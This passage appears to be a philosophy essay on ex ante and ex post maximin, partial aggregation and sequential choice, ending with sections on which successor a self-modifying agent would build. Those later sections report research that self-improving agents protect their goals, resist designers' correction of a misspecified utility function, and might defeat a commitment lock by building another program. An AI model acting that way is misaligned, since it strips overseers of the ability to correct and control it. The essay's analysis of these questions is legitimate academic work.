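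Going back as far as possible isn't a solution. At a point where everyone had the same chance of occupying every position in society, each person's expected welfare would equal the average under any policy. Ex ante maximin would therefore recommend the policy with the highest average welfare, as utilitarianism does for a fixed population. A rule adopted to protect the worst off would no longer give them any priority.

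A more promising answer is to start counting chances when the claims arose, or when the agent became responsible for dealing with them. The mother can reasonably ignore chances her children had before she owned a treat. But this is a moral judgement about which chances count, and reasonable people could disagree about it. In the hospital, the judgement depends on whether yesterday's draw was a fair way to treat Ann, who had no ticket of her own.

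### When the reason for the plan has gone

Gustafsson's example with Alice, Bob and a coin is harder for this position. After the toss, the planner chooses between giving each of them 4 and giving the winner 9 and the loser 0. A square-root prioritarian who scores the whole plan chooses the unequal distribution however the coin lands. This gives both people the higher expectation at the start, so Gustafsson's objection no longer applies.

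But if the coin lands heads, Bob gets nothing when he could have had 4. The planner can tell him that he would have had 9 on tails. That reply has some force in the hospital case, because there is only one dose and the coin was a fair way to decide which patient got it. Here the planner could still give both people the same amount, so no one needs a coin to settle their claims. The gamble was meant to raise people's expectations, but after heads Bob's expectation is zero.

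Bradley and Stefánsson's argument fits this case less well. One can say that Bob benefited from having an even chance of 9, and that equal shares after heads would deny Alice that same chance. That is a reason to respect her win, especially if both agreed to the gamble, but it must be weighed against the planner's original reason for caring about the worse-off person. A prioritarian who cares about people's prospects can accept Bob's loss, but one who cares about how badly off people actually end up will find 4 each the better result, and should probably have used an ex post rule from the start.

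## Pairwise claims and partial aggregation over a series of choices

An agent that follows ex post maximin never abandons its plan, but an agent that compares people's claims might. Even if it knows every choice it will face and what each option will do, and follows its rule correctly every time, it may end up with a result that is unacceptable under that same rule.

Most of the debate concerns partial (or limited) aggregation, the view that claims may be added together only when they are close enough in seriousness to the strongest opposing claim. A typical supporter would save a million people from paralysis rather than one person from death, but would save one person from death rather than any number of people from headaches. Stricter pairwise-claims rules never add claims together, and the argument against them is simpler.

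### A year for one person or a minute for a million

T. M. Scanlon's anti-aggregation principle forbids sparing many people minor harms when one could instead spare fewer people far more serious ones. Gustafsson (2015) argues in *Sequential Dominance and the Anti-Aggregation Principle* that this principle conflicts with another, which he calls sequential dominance. Under sequential dominance, people do something wrong if they knowingly perform a series of acts whose outcome is worse for everyone than that of another series they could have performed.

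Parfit had already described a case of this kind, which the blog post *Parfit on Aggregation and Iteration* (2012) quotes. In a community of just over a million people, someone can give one member an extra year of life or give each of the others an extra minute. The same choice comes up once for every member. If the person always chooses the year, everyone gains one year, which is about half a million minutes. Always choosing the minutes would give everyone a million minutes, or about a year more.

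Gustafsson shows that the conflict arises however much worse a harm must be to count as "much more serious". Suppose the threshold is ten times as bad, and there are twelve people. In each of twelve rounds, an agent can spare a different person a harm of 10 or spare each of the other eleven a harm of 1. Helping the one person each time spares everyone a total of 10, while helping the others each time would spare everyone 11. If the threshold were a thousand times as bad, the same conflict would arise with 1,002 people.

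The blog post concludes that giving one person the year is wrong even if the choice comes up only once, because the choices are all alike and none affects the others. A commenter objects that taking fifty doses of Tylenol in fifty minutes would be wrong, but one dose might be fine. The author replies that the effect of each dose depends on the earlier ones, whereas a year of life for one person is worth the same whatever happens to the rest. The commenter accepts this but suggests that whether a choice is right might still depend on how many such choices there are. This is plausible here because the same people lose minutes of life each time. Over the whole series, each person's loss adds up to nearly two years, which is not trivial.

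### Buttons in a corridor

This reply isn't available when the choices affect different people. Dougherty (2013), in *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance*, argued that two common judgements are inconsistent: that it is wrong to cure many headaches instead of saving a life, and that it is fine to expose someone to a tiny risk of death while curing their headache. Anyone who imposes this risk on enough people will probably kill one of them.

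In *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*, Horton (2020) gives a risk-based argument that no partially aggregative view can be adequate. Wu (2021) restates the argument in *Aggregation and Reductio* with three slightly simplified cases, in which N is an enormous number.

1. By snapping your fingers, you can cure one person's headache, with a one in N chance that someone else will die.
2. By snapping your fingers, you can cure N headaches, but one random member of another group of N people will die.
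3. You walk down a corridor with N rooms on each side. Every room on the left contains a person with a headache, and every room on the right contains someone else. A button between each pair of rooms cures the headache on the left and gives the person on the right one ticket in a lottery with N tickets. At the end, a random draw picks one ticket, and anyone who holds it dies.

Partial aggregationists think you should snap in the first case, since people routinely take such risks when they drive to get someone aspirin, but must not snap in the second. Pressing any one button in the corridor has the same effects as the first snap, and pressing them all has the same effects as the second, curing N headaches and killing one person. So it seems you should press each button but must not press them all.

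### The same conflict without risk

A partial aggregationist might respond by giving up one of the judgements about risk. Wu shows that this isn't enough, using an example called Islands in which every result is certain. It assumes a version of partial aggregation with three verdicts:

- Saving 20 people's arms takes priority over saving one life.
- Saving 20 people's fingers takes priority over saving one arm.
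- Saving one life takes priority over saving any number of fingers.

An agent knows that it will have to choose between two islands on each of three days. Different people live on each island.

| Day | One island | The other island | The rule requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | A: 2 lives | D: 40 arms | D |
| Tuesday | B: 80 arms | E: 1,600 fingers | E |
| Wednesday | C: 3,200 fingers | F: 1 life | F |

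The agent saves 1 life, 40 arms and 1,600 fingers. It could have saved 2 lives, 80 arms and 3,200 fingers. In a single choice between these two results, any plausible version of partial aggregation would have required the larger rescue.

The verdicts form a cycle: enough arms outweigh a life, enough fingers outweigh an arm, and a life outweighs any number of fingers. Following the cycle once halves the number of lives, arms and fingers saved, and the loss can be larger. Suppose the choices are between saving 10 lives and 200 arms, then 2,000 arms and 40,000 fingers, then 400,000 fingers and 1 life. The same three verdicts favor the 200 arms, the 40,000 fingers and the 1 life, which is a tenth as many of each as the opposite choices would save.

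Islands doesn't violate sequential dominance, because the people on D, E and F are better off than they would have been under the other plan. But partial aggregationists can't dismiss it for that reason, because preferring the larger rescue is part of their own view. A similar reversal can occur when groups are combined. In *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, Hart (2024) describes Horton's earlier objection that, on some versions of partial aggregation, two losing groups can together defeat the two groups that beat them, and argues that it isn't fatal.

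### From single choices to a series

Wu identifies three principles that together turn the daily verdicts into a contradiction:

1. **Moral Equivalence.** If an act is right as a one-off choice, it is also right as a step in a series where it has the same effects and doesn't change the other choices.
2. **Individual Choices to Sequences.** If each step is right, the whole series is right.
3. **Sequences to Outcomes.** If the whole series is right, it is also right to choose its outcome over the outcome of making the opposite choice at every step.

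"Right" can mean either permitted or required, so the principles have several versions. Wu argues that each version conflicts with ordinary moral or practical judgements.

If "right" means "permitted" throughout, the principles conflict with parity. Two things are on a par when you prefer neither, even if one is slightly improved. Suppose coffee and tea are on a par for you. On Monday you can have coffee with a dollar or plain tea, and on Tuesday tea with a dollar or plain coffee. You may choose the plain tea on Monday and the plain coffee on Tuesday. But you would never choose those two drinks over the same two drinks with two dollars, which the other options would have given you.

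This version also conflicts with supererogation, the idea that some good acts go beyond duty. You are permitted to refuse to give up a minute fraction of a dollar so that one stranger gains a dollar. If you refuse every time you face this choice, you keep one dollar in total, and an enormous number of strangers each miss out on a dollar. Yet if you could give them all a dollar in a single choice by giving up yours, you would have to do so.

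If "right" means required throughout, the principles conflict with personal prerogatives, which limit how much morality can demand. It seems you must suffer one more second of pain to spare a hundred people an hour of it, but nobody has to suffer for decades to spare others an hour each. Wu's example mistakenly equates 20,000 seconds with about five and a half decades, when it is only about five and a half hours. Reaching 55 years would take around 1.7 billion choices. At a hundred people per choice, that would spare more than 170 billion people an hour of pain each, and it is less obvious that someone could refuse to suffer for decades to do that.

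These examples differ from Islands in ways that weaken their support for partial aggregation. In the coffee case, you can follow every verdict and still collect both dollars, since no verdict requires you to leave them. In Islands, the daily verdicts are requirements, so an agent who follows them can't avoid the worse result. The prerogatives case does involve requirements, but they lead to a sacrifice that is admirable and optional, whereas those in Islands lead to a result that the rule forbids the agent to choose directly.

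A critic can create a problem for Islands with only a weaker version of the principles, in which a series of required steps must at least be permitted. Wu's counterexample to this version comes from Warren Quinn. A person wears a machine that gives electric shocks at settings from 0 to 1,000. Each turn of the dial barely increases the pain and earns the person $10,000, so it seems right to turn it every time. But after a thousand turns the person has $10 million and excruciating pain, and would have been better off with neither.

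Wu accepts that cyclical preferences like these are more controversial than partial aggregation, but argues that it would be arbitrary to keep the weaker version and reject the others. There is a reason to treat them differently, however, because an agent can use a permission wisely or badly but has no such freedom under a requirement. Rejecting the weaker version means accepting that an agent can do what morality requires on every occasion and, as a result, save only a tenth of the people it could have saved. Although not a contradiction, this is a serious drawback in a rule meant to help people according to the strength of their claims.

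### Three islands in fog

An agent can also combine verdicts across the possible states of the world by asking what it would do in each. Kowalczyk (2024), in *A new puzzle for limited aggregation*, shows that this can lead a partial aggregationist to an option that is worse for everyone. A captain has enough medicine for only one of three islands. Without it, the only person on A will die, 1,000 people on B will each lose an arm, and a million people on C will each lose a finger. Partial aggregation favors helping B over A, C over B, and A over C.

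Fog hides the ship's position. Three positions are equally likely, and in each the captain can reach two of the islands. Going to the more remote of the two causes a stressful delay for the people there.

| Position | Nearer island | More remote island | Choice if the captain could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | B |
| 2 | B | C | C |
| 3 | C | A | A |

The farther island is the right choice in every position, so it seems the captain should head for it without waiting for the fog to lift. But each islander has a one in three chance of rescue either way, and going to the nearer island would spare them the delay. If the islanders were rational and self-interested, they would all vote to replace the captain with one who would commit to the nearer island.

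Ex post maximin can also reject an option that everyone prefers, but doing so avoids an unequal result. The captain avoids no such result by heading for the more remote island. Both options give an equal chance of rescuing only A, only B or only C, and the more remote island just adds the stress. A rule that scored each final distribution and averaged the scores would select the nearer island. Partial aggregation selects the more remote one because it compares each result with what would have happened in the same position under the other option.

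Kowalczyk distinguishes two ways to extend partial aggregation to risk. The ex ante version calculates each person's expected harm and then adds up the relevant expected harms, so the captain should go to the nearer island. The ex post version adds up the relevant harms in each state and then takes the expected value of the totals, so the captain should go to the more remote island.

Taking the expected value last doesn't solve the problem in Horton's corridor. A single press kills someone only if one particular ticket out of N comes up. With any other ticket, the headache is the only harm at stake, so the ex post version requires you to press. But if you must choose between pressing every button and pressing none, someone dies whichever ticket comes up, so the headaches never count and you must press none. The ex ante version avoids this conflict because nobody's risk of death is more than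 one in N, but it therefore allows you to press every button and cure the headaches even though someone is certain to die.

The ex ante version also has a problem when information arrives during the voyage. The captain sets out for the nearer island, the fog lifts, and the people on the farther island now have the stronger claim. Turning round delays their rescue, so they end up worse off than if the captain had gone to them directly.

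Kowalczyk (2022), in *People in Suitcases*, finds the same pattern in a rule that forbids killing one person to save others unless doing so improves everyone's prospects. Three people are trapped in suitcases, two on a trolley track and one on a footbridge above. Pushing the footbridge suitcase onto the track would stop the trolley before it reached the other two. While nobody knows who is where, pushing cuts everyone's risk of death from two thirds to one third, so the agent starts to push a slow lever. An hour later the three people look out. The one on the footbridge no longer has anything to gain, so the agent stops. The two on the track die, as they would have if the agent had never started, and the attempt has traumatised the third.

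### Applying the rule to acts or to plans

Wu also rejects the three principles because they combine two ways of deciding. Under the Immediate Perspective, an agent judges only the choice in front of it, including any effect on its later options. Under the Planning Perspective, it compares the outcomes of every available series of choices and picks a series that leads to one of the best. Moral Equivalence fits the Immediate Perspective, and Sequences to Outcomes fits the Planning Perspective. Wu thinks it strange to assume that both perspectives govern the same choice. Wu says the two perspectives give the same answers in any finite series where pairwise choices are transitive, meaning that if you may choose X over Y and Y over Z, you may also choose X over Z. Ordinary choices are usually transitive, which may be why people rarely notice the difference. The choices in the coffee and tea case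 aren't, because you may choose plain coffee over tea, and tea over coffee with a dollar, but not plain coffee over coffee with a dollar.

Naive and sophisticated choosers take the Immediate Perspective, and resolute choosers take the Planning Perspective. Sophistication doesn't help in Islands, because an agent that foresees saving E and F still has to choose between A and D on Monday, and still saves D. Wu defends this choice by pointing out that nothing the agent does on Monday affects the people on the other four islands, so it is hard to see how they could give the agent a reason to save A.

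Horton objects to both approaches. An agent that judges each act separately would have to save A, B and C if it could save them all at once on Monday, yet over three days it must save D, E and F. It seems wrong that so many lives and limbs should depend on how the choices are divided up. An agent that follows the best plan but might die after Monday should save D if it will die and A if it won't, even though its survival makes no difference to anyone on either island. Wu replies that each objection relies on the intuition behind the other perspective, so partial aggregationists need only decide which perspective is correct. But whichever they choose, one of the two objections will still apply.

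Wu suggests that the answer may depend on the case, with planning appropriate when the choices affect the same people repeatedly. That would resolve the case of Parfit's community, where everyone would prefer the plan that always gives out minutes. In Islands, each choice affects different people, so the agent would judge each act separately and the loss would remain.

Judging whole plans is also difficult, because there may be no best plan. Wu says that the Planning Perspective requires the agent to save A, B and C. This is correct if the only other plan is to save D, E and F, but with two options on each of three days, there are eight plans. Saving A, B and C loses to saving A, B and F, because the only difference is that the first plan saves 3,200 fingers and the second saves one life. Saving A, B and F loses to saving D, B and F, because 40 arms outweigh two lives. Saving D, B and F loses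 to saving D, E and F, because 1,600 fingers outweigh 80 arms. Saving D, E and F loses to saving A, B and C. Each of the other four plans also loses to another plan, so none of the eight is best.

The agent therefore needs a version of the rule that can handle more than two options. Kowalczyk sets this problem aside. One version, in *On Limited Aggregation*, is to choose an alternative that satisfies the greatest sum of relevant claims, weighted by strength. The result depends on which claims count as relevant. Suppose a life counts for 100, an arm for 6 and a finger for 0.4, which fits the exchange rates in Islands.

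| How the agent decides | Islands saved | Lives | Arms | Fingers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One day at a time | D, E, F | 1 | 40 | 1,600 |
| One choice between two fixed plans | A, B, C | 2 | 80 | 3,200 |
| All eight plans, compared in pairs | No plan is best | – | – | – |
| All eight plans, ignoring fingers because lives are at stake | D, B, F | 1 | 120 | 0 |
| All eight plans, adding every claim | D, E, C | 0 | 40 | 4,800 |

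If the agent ignores fingers only where saving them would mean losing a life, it drops only the claims on C and ends up with D, E and F again. Adding up every claim gives the same answer for acts and plans, but it saves no lives, which is the kind of result partial aggregation was meant to prevent.

Ignoring all the fingers gives the agent a definite plan, but the people on E could reasonably complain. Their claims conflict only with those of people who would lose an arm, and they would have won if Tuesday had been the only day. They lose because someone's life is at stake on another island on another day. If an agent planned for all its working days at once, someone's life would almost always be at stake on one of them, so the agent would almost never give any weight to a finger.

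## Which successor an agent with such a rule would build

A planner that can't rely on its own later choices can hand them to someone else, as the doctor might by ordering a colleague to follow the coin. An agent that can edit its own program can go further and decide what kind of agent will make its later choices. That agent, whether a new program or an edited version of the old one, is its successor. The agent uses its current rule to choose the successor, so the choice tests that rule by its own standard.

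### Approving one's own kind

A rule is reflectively consistent if an agent that follows it would approve a successor with the same rule. It is reflectively stable if the agent would approve only such successors. The usual example of a rule that is consistent but not stable is satisficing, which accepts any option whose expected utility is above a fixed level. If the level is 10, a satisficer would accept another satisficer that it expects to achieve 12, but it would also accept an expected-utility maximiser that it expects to achieve 15. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible will ordinarily approve only successors with the same aim, since a successor with any other aim would produce fewer paperclips.

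Ex post maximin resembles satisficing in this respect. Ex post leximin differs from maximin only when options tie at the lowest rank, so a maximin agent loses nothing by its own standard if it installs a leximin successor. A leximin agent would refuse to install a maximin successor, because that successor might break ties badly. A maximin agent that sometimes replaces itself with a successor it rates as equally good could therefore become a leximin agent and remain one.

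An agent's preference for a successor that follows its own rule isn't evidence that the rule is right. Arbital's *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom* gives the example of Gandhi, who refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he foresees that he would then kill them. A paperclip maximiser would refuse to become Gandhi for the same kind of reason. We can expect a self-improving agent to correct its mistakes about physics, but it has no similar reason to correct its aims. If a utilitarian agent and a leximin agent each approve only successors that follow their own rule, this doesn't favour either rule.

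### Judging the successor by the present rule

Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that almost all self-improving systems will protect their utility functions from modification, because an agent is more likely to achieve its present goal if its future self pursues the same one. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) turned this argument into a theorem in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and identified the conditions under which it holds.

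In their model, every action has two parts. The agent does something in the world, and it also chooses the policy or utility function it will use at the next step. What it chooses depends on how it values the future. A "hedonistic" agent scores future events by whatever utility function it will have at the time. If a chess program of this kind finds a bug that lets it set its utility to the maximum whatever happens, it does so and loses interest in chess. An "ignorant" agent scores the future by its present utility function, but assumes that it will go on choosing as it does now. It is indifferent between keeping its policy and replacing it with a terrible one. A "realistic" agent uses its present utility function and also predicts how its successor will behave. It scores an action as

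E[u + γV],

where u is the utility of the next step by its present standard, V is the value, by the same standard, of what the successor will do, and γ is a discount on later utility.

Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later installs is also optimal by the original utility function. The guarantee covers only situations the agent reaches, so a successor may behave differently in cases that never arise. It may also run faster or be written differently.

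Ex post maximin can satisfy these conditions. The model adds up utilities over time, but each utility may depend on the whole history. In a problem with a fixed end, the agent can therefore assign zero utility to every step before the last and set the final utility equal to the lowest lifetime welfare. The theorem doesn't cover ex post leximin, because no single number represents its ranking, though the same reasoning works one rank at a time.

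The proof works because a policy's value in the model is an average over what the agent might observe next. A successor that does worse after one observation and no better after the others therefore lowers the average. Under ex ante rules such as maximin, a plan's value isn't an average of the values of its branches. In the hospital case with the older drug, treating Ann scores higher than treating Bob once Bob has won the toss, yet before the toss, the plan to follow the coin scores higher than the plan to treat Ann whoever wins. An agent that uses ex ante maximin can pass on either the rule or today's ranking of plans to its successor, but not both, whereas an expected-utility maximiser can always pass on both.

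Everitt and colleagues mention a similar difficulty with agents that learn their goals. A realistic agent whose utility function changes as it learns will want to turn itself into one that no longer learns, because it judges those future changes by its present function. An ex ante agent likewise foresees that the coin will change its ranking, and has a reason to prevent that.

### What each kind of agent would install

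An ex post agent that takes expected values never abandons its plan, so it has no dynamic reason to want a successor with a different rule.

Suppose an ex ante agent is a program that allots the dose in the hospital with the older drug. Before the toss, it can install any successor to act afterwards.

| Successor | Treats if Ann wins | Treats if Bob wins | Expected welfare (Ann, Bob) | Ex ante maximin score before the toss |
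|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ex ante maximin, applied afresh | Ann | Ann | 1, 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Ex post maximin | Ann | Ann | 1, 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Utilitarian | Ann | Ann | 1, 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Carries out the first plan | Ann | Bob | 0.5, 0.55 | 0.5 |

The program rejects a successor that would apply the same rule afresh, so the rule isn't reflectively consistent in this case. It doesn't favor the two expected-utility maximisers in the table either, since they would also treat Ann whoever wins the toss. It would choose a successor that follows the coin. This could be a program with a list of instructions, or one that scores whole plans from the moment of its installation, as Machina's mother does. A program that scores whole plans this way would keep its own rule, because the plan that was best at the start remains best when the program scores it again.

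The successor's behavior also depends on when the agent builds it. In the earlier example with ten tickets, a program that installs its successor before the draw will build one that gives Ann the dose if the draw leaves the choice open. A program with the same rule that installs its successor after the draw will build one that tosses a coin. Each successor has a settled ranking of plans and no reason to adopt the other's.

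Arbital describes something similar for causal decision theory, which judges an act only by what it causes. An agent with this theory builds a successor that follows a different one. The successor can be reflectively consistent without ever adopting the theory that updateless agents follow. Building a successor can therefore remove a conflict between an agent's present and future choices without showing which decision theory was right to start with.

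In Wu's Islands case, a claims-based agent that judges each act separately saves D, E and F over the three days. Suppose, however, that on Sunday it must install one successor for all three days. Installing the successor is a single act that affects all six islands, so the agent must compare whole plans even if it still judges each act separately.

The agent prefers a successor that saves A, B and C to one that saves D, E and F, but further comparisons between pairs of plans lead it back to D, E and F. An agent free to rewrite itself on Sunday could repeat this cycle indefinitely. It would approve each rewrite even if every one gave somebody a headache, because a headache is too minor to reverse any of the comparisons.

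The agent can stop by adopting a version of its rule that ranks all eight plans at once, but different versions select different plans, as the earlier comparison showed. It could also install a separate successor each morning, and it would then save D, E and F again. So Horton's complaint that too much depends on how the choices are divided up also applies to building successors.

Kowalczyk's captain has a simpler reason to want a different successor. Under the ex ante version of partial aggregation, he would turn round if the fog lifted, so he would rather install an autopilot that ignores what the fog had hidden.

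### When a weighted sum can carry out the plan

A plan for many patients and many possible events could be far too long to write down. The agent can instead give its successor one weight per person and an instruction to maximise the weighted sum of their welfare, if two conditions hold. First, the lists of expected welfare that the agent can bring about must form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two attainable lists is also attainable. Lotteries between plans ensure this. Second, the rule W must be increasing, so that raising everyone's expected welfare raises the score, and concave, so that a mixture of two lists scores at least the average of their scores. Ex ante maximin and ex ante prioritarianism meet the second condition.

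The argument goes as follows.

1. Let x be the best attainable list of expectations, and collect all the lists that W ranks above x. None of them is attainable, and because W is concave, they form a convex set as well.
2. Two convex sets that don't overlap can always be separated by a straight line, or by a plane if there are more than two people. All the lists on such a line have the same weighted sum, for some fixed set of weights. The attainable lists lie on one side and the better lists on the other.
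3. No weight is negative, because improving a better list for one person can't take it across the line.
4. Raising everyone's expectation in x by a tiny amount gives a better list, so x must lie on the line itself. No attainable list therefore has a larger weighted sum than x.

For example, suppose Ann gains 3 if she gets a dose and Ben gains 1, and the program can use any lottery. If it treats Ann with probability p and Ben otherwise, Ann's expected gain is 3p and Ben's is 1 − p. Maximin sets p to 1/4, which gives each an expected gain of 0.75. The matching weights are 1 for Ann and 3 for Ben, so treating Ann scores 1 × 3 = 3 and treating Ben scores 3 × 1 = 3.

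The weighted sum is therefore indifferent between treating Ann, treating Ben and every lottery between them, so the program has to specify the one-in-four lottery separately. Nor can the original rule be inferred from the weights. A prioritarian who adds up the square roots of expected welfare would treat Ann with probability 3/4, giving her an expectation of 2.25 and Ben 0.25, and the weights that support this plan are also 1 and 3.

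Fixed weights also fail if the facts change. Suppose the successor learns Ann's actual gain before it treats anyone.

| Ann's gain | Maximin's chance of treating Ann | Lowest expectation under maximin | Choice with weights 1 and 3 | Lowest expectation with these weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/3 | 0.67 | Ben | 0 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 0.75 | Any lottery | Between 0 and 0.75 |
| 4 | 1/5 | 0.80 | Ann | 0 |

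If Ann's gain turns out to be 4, the successor always treats her, because 4 is more than 3, and Ben has no chance of treatment. The weights only reproduce a plan that protected the worst off in the circumstances the program accounted for, and they contain no instruction to protect whoever is worst off.

The weights do much better if the program foresees the variation. Suppose it knows that Ann's gain is equally likely to be any amount between 2 and 4, and that the successor will measure it before choosing whom to treat. The best plan is to treat Ann if her gain is above about 3.58 and Ben otherwise, which gives each of them an expected gain of 0.79. A successor with weights of 1 for Ann and 3.58 for Ben would follow this plan without a lottery, because exact ties almost never occur. A successor that applied ex ante maximin afresh after each measurement would give each of them an expected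 gain of only 0.74. The program would therefore prefer a successor that maximises a weighted sum to one that keeps its own non-aggregative rule.

An agent that uses ex post maximin wouldn't build such a successor. In the first example with Ida, Joel and Kim, it chooses option C, which gives everyone 6, over A (2, 9, 9) and B (9, 5, 5). Suppose the weights add up to 1 and Ida's weight is a. Then A scores 9 − 7a, B scores 5 + 4a and C scores 6. C does at least as well as A only if a is at least 3/7, and at least as well as B only if a is at most 1/4, so no weights would select C. An ex ante maximin agent would mix A and B to give everyone an expectation of 6.45, and some weights rank that mixture at least as high as any other option. The ex post agent values the same mixture at only 3.91. The ex post agent maximises expected utility in every choice, but by its own standard it would be a mistake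 to hand its choices to a weighted-sum maximiser.

The weights also stay fixed only while everyone's expectations use the same probabilities. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), and again with Stuart Russell in *Servant of Many Masters* (2017), Andrew Critch studies a machine that serves two people with different beliefs. Critch proves that the machine's policy is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy could help one person without hurting the other, exactly when it maximises a weighted sum of the two people's expectations, each calculated using that person's own beliefs. The machine must also give more weight over time to whoever better predicts what it observes.

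Suppose the weights start equal, and a test gives a result that Ann thought 80% likely and Ben thought 20% likely. From then on, Ann's interests count four times as much as Ben's. Both could accept this policy at the start, since each expects to predict well. But an egalitarian has no reason to want it, because Ben's poor prediction doesn't make his need less serious.

### Whether exploitation favors expected utility

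The best-known argument that advanced agents will maximise expected utility concerns exploitation. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gives the example of someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and so wastes time and energy driving in circles. Competition can remove only the weaknesses that competitors already exploit, but a self-improving agent can look for every weakness in itself. Omohundro expects it to remove them all if this doesn't take too many resources. He takes the expected utility theorem to show that an agent without such weaknesses must behave as if it maximises expected utility.

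The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that no theorem establishes this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem shows that an agent's preferences fit expected utility if and only if they satisfy certain axioms, but it does not concern exploitation. Dutch book arguments do describe sure losses, but they constrain degrees of belief, not preferences. The complete class theorem covers dominated policies but assumes that the agent has complete and transitive preferences. Money-pump arguments try to connect the axioms with losses, but they depend on further assumptions about how the agent would choose.

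Thornley concentrates on completeness, the requirement that an agent can compare any two options. Suppose an agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album, and adding a dollar to either doesn't change this. It might give up the egg for a choice between the album and the egg minus a dollar, and then take the egg minus a dollar. It can avoid this by never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. Thornley proves that this policy never makes the agent act against a preference, as long as its strict preferences are transitive and it foresees the trades and its own later choices.

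This policy could help a claims-based agent that regards some options as on a par, but it doesn't help the doctor who pays twice. Once she has paid to follow the coin and Bob has won, she likes both of her remaining options less than the original order to treat Ann, which she turned down. The policy would forbid everything she can still do. Thornley's proof concerns a series of choices with no chance events in between. When there are chance events, bad luck can leave an agent with no option as good as the one it gave up.

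In a paper summarised by Harris, the philosopher Adam Bales also rejects the exploitation argument. He denies that AI will necessarily avoid exploitation, that avoiding it requires maximising expected utility, and that we could predict an agent's behaviour from knowing that it maximises expected utility. The argument clearly fails to establish the continuity axiom. An agent that violates continuity might pay a penny to avoid any risk of some disaster, however small, but nobody has shown that it can be led into a guaranteed loss. The same is true of an agent that follows ex post leximin, so the threat of exploitation gives it no reason to change its rule.

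A weaker version of the argument survives these objections. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends it as a pressure on agents, which doesn't require a theorem about where they must end up. A naive ex ante agent loses by paying twice, so it has a reason to stop. It can do so either by maximising expected utility or by keeping to its plan. Before the toss, the program in the hospital scores a plan-keeping successor at 0.5 and a utilitarian one at 0.1, so its present rule favors building the plan-keeper. The pressure favors a weighted sum mainly when the plan covers so many possibilities that storing and using a few weights would take much less memory and computation.

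Consistent agents can also be exploited in ways unrelated to Independence. Suppose 100 people have welfare 10 each, and someone threatens to reduce one of them to 1 unless they all give up 8. An ex post maximin agent gives in, because the lowest level is then 2 instead of 1. A utilitarian would compare totals of 200 and 991 and refuse. If the person making the threat can inspect the agent's program, the maximin agent might do better to install a successor that always refuses, to deter such threats.

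Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with a similar exception to the drive to preserve goals. An agent may add a desire for retribution to its utility function and reveal this to others as a deterrent. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) extend the idea to bargaining, promises and blackmail, and point out that this works only if others can observe at least part of the utility function. An ex post maximin agent in a world of blackmailers may therefore have a better reason to change its rule than an ex ante agent that nobody threatens.

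### Locks and changed preferences

*On The Independence Axiom* (2026) defends plan-keeping in general. The essay compares Independence with Euclid's parallel postulate, which mathematicians tried for centuries to prove before discovering consistent geometries without it. It accepts Hammond's theorem but, like McClennen, gives up forward-looking choice. It argues that if an agent never abandons its plan, nobody can make it pay to reverse that plan.

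The original essay said that sophisticated choosers were also safe from money pumps. Thornley replied in the comments that they sometimes knowingly pay for what they could have had for free, which is the usual definition of being money-pumped, and the essay's author conceded the point. Thornley also raised Gustafsson's dilemma for resolute choice. When the agent must carry out its plan, it either acts against its own preferences or has changed them, and it can't defend its earlier preferences by changing them.

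The author answers that some agents have an unchanging preference about the whole course of events, so they face neither problem. The example is ergodicity economics, a theory associated with the physicist Ole Peters, in which an agent chooses the strategy that makes its wealth grow fastest in the long run. This example isn't convincing because, as one commenter points out, every dynamically consistent agent can be said to keep to its plan, including one that satisfies Independence. The author would need a case where a fresh evaluation recommends something else and the agent keeps to its plan anyway. Another commenter doubts that the agents in ergodicity economics violate Independence, because maximising the expected logarithm of wealth gives the same choices when gains are multiplicative. The author replies that the two rules differ when gains are additive.

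In the hospital case, a fresh evaluation after Bob wins favors Ann, while an agent that scores the whole plan still favors Bob. The second agent escapes Gustafsson's dilemma, but only because its preference was about whole plans from the start. A program that applies ex ante maximin afresh at each step lacks that preference. It can rewrite itself into a successor that has one, and the successor will then treat Bob without acting against any preference. This is enough to predict what the program would do, but it doesn't justify the original rule, because the program gets the result it preferred by giving that rule up.

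Whether the program can bind itself also depends on the method. It might keep its rule and add a lock that prevents any change after the toss, but if Bob wins, it would then gain 0.1 by defeating the lock. Omohundro argues that an intelligent system treats such barriers as problems to solve, and might build another program to do what it can't do itself. A successor that prefers to follow the coin has no reason to escape the commitment. That preference also makes mistakes hard to correct, because, as Everitt and colleagues note, a realistic agent resists its designers' attempts to change a badly specified utility function.

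### How much an agent must know about its successor

An agent rarely knows exactly what its successor will do. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study when an agent can trust its successor anyway. They call an agent at one moment the trustor and an agent at another the trustee. The trustor trusts the trustee if it wouldn't prefer to modify the trustee when given the chance. A set of properties "tiles" if earlier versions of an agent trust later versions to keep those properties.

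Their results concern updateless agents that maximise expected utility. In a standard example of updateless choice, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks the agent for $10, and on tails it pays the agent $100 if the agent would have paid on heads. Once the agent has seen heads, it can only lose by paying, but an updateless agent pays anyway because the policy of paying was worth $45 on average before the toss.

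One theorem applies to an agent that chooses its whole policy at once, when a policy's value depends only on how the agent behaves and not on how it reaches its decisions. For any policy that includes self-modification, another policy produces the same behaviour without it. Both have the same value, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

This proof also works for an ex ante maximin agent that scores whole policies, because it doesn't depend on how the agent calculates a policy's value. Such an agent could also refuse threats as part of its policy, so it wouldn't need to rewrite itself to deter people who can predict it. This kind of stability therefore requires only updatelessness, not expected utility.

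Demski and colleagues find the theorem unsatisfying because a powerful agent can't work out every response in advance. They also study an agent that chooses one response at a time, while uncertain about its responses to other observations. This agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it earns $10 if it presses a green button on both of two occasions, $5 if it presses a red button on both, and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red on the other occasion, it presses red now.

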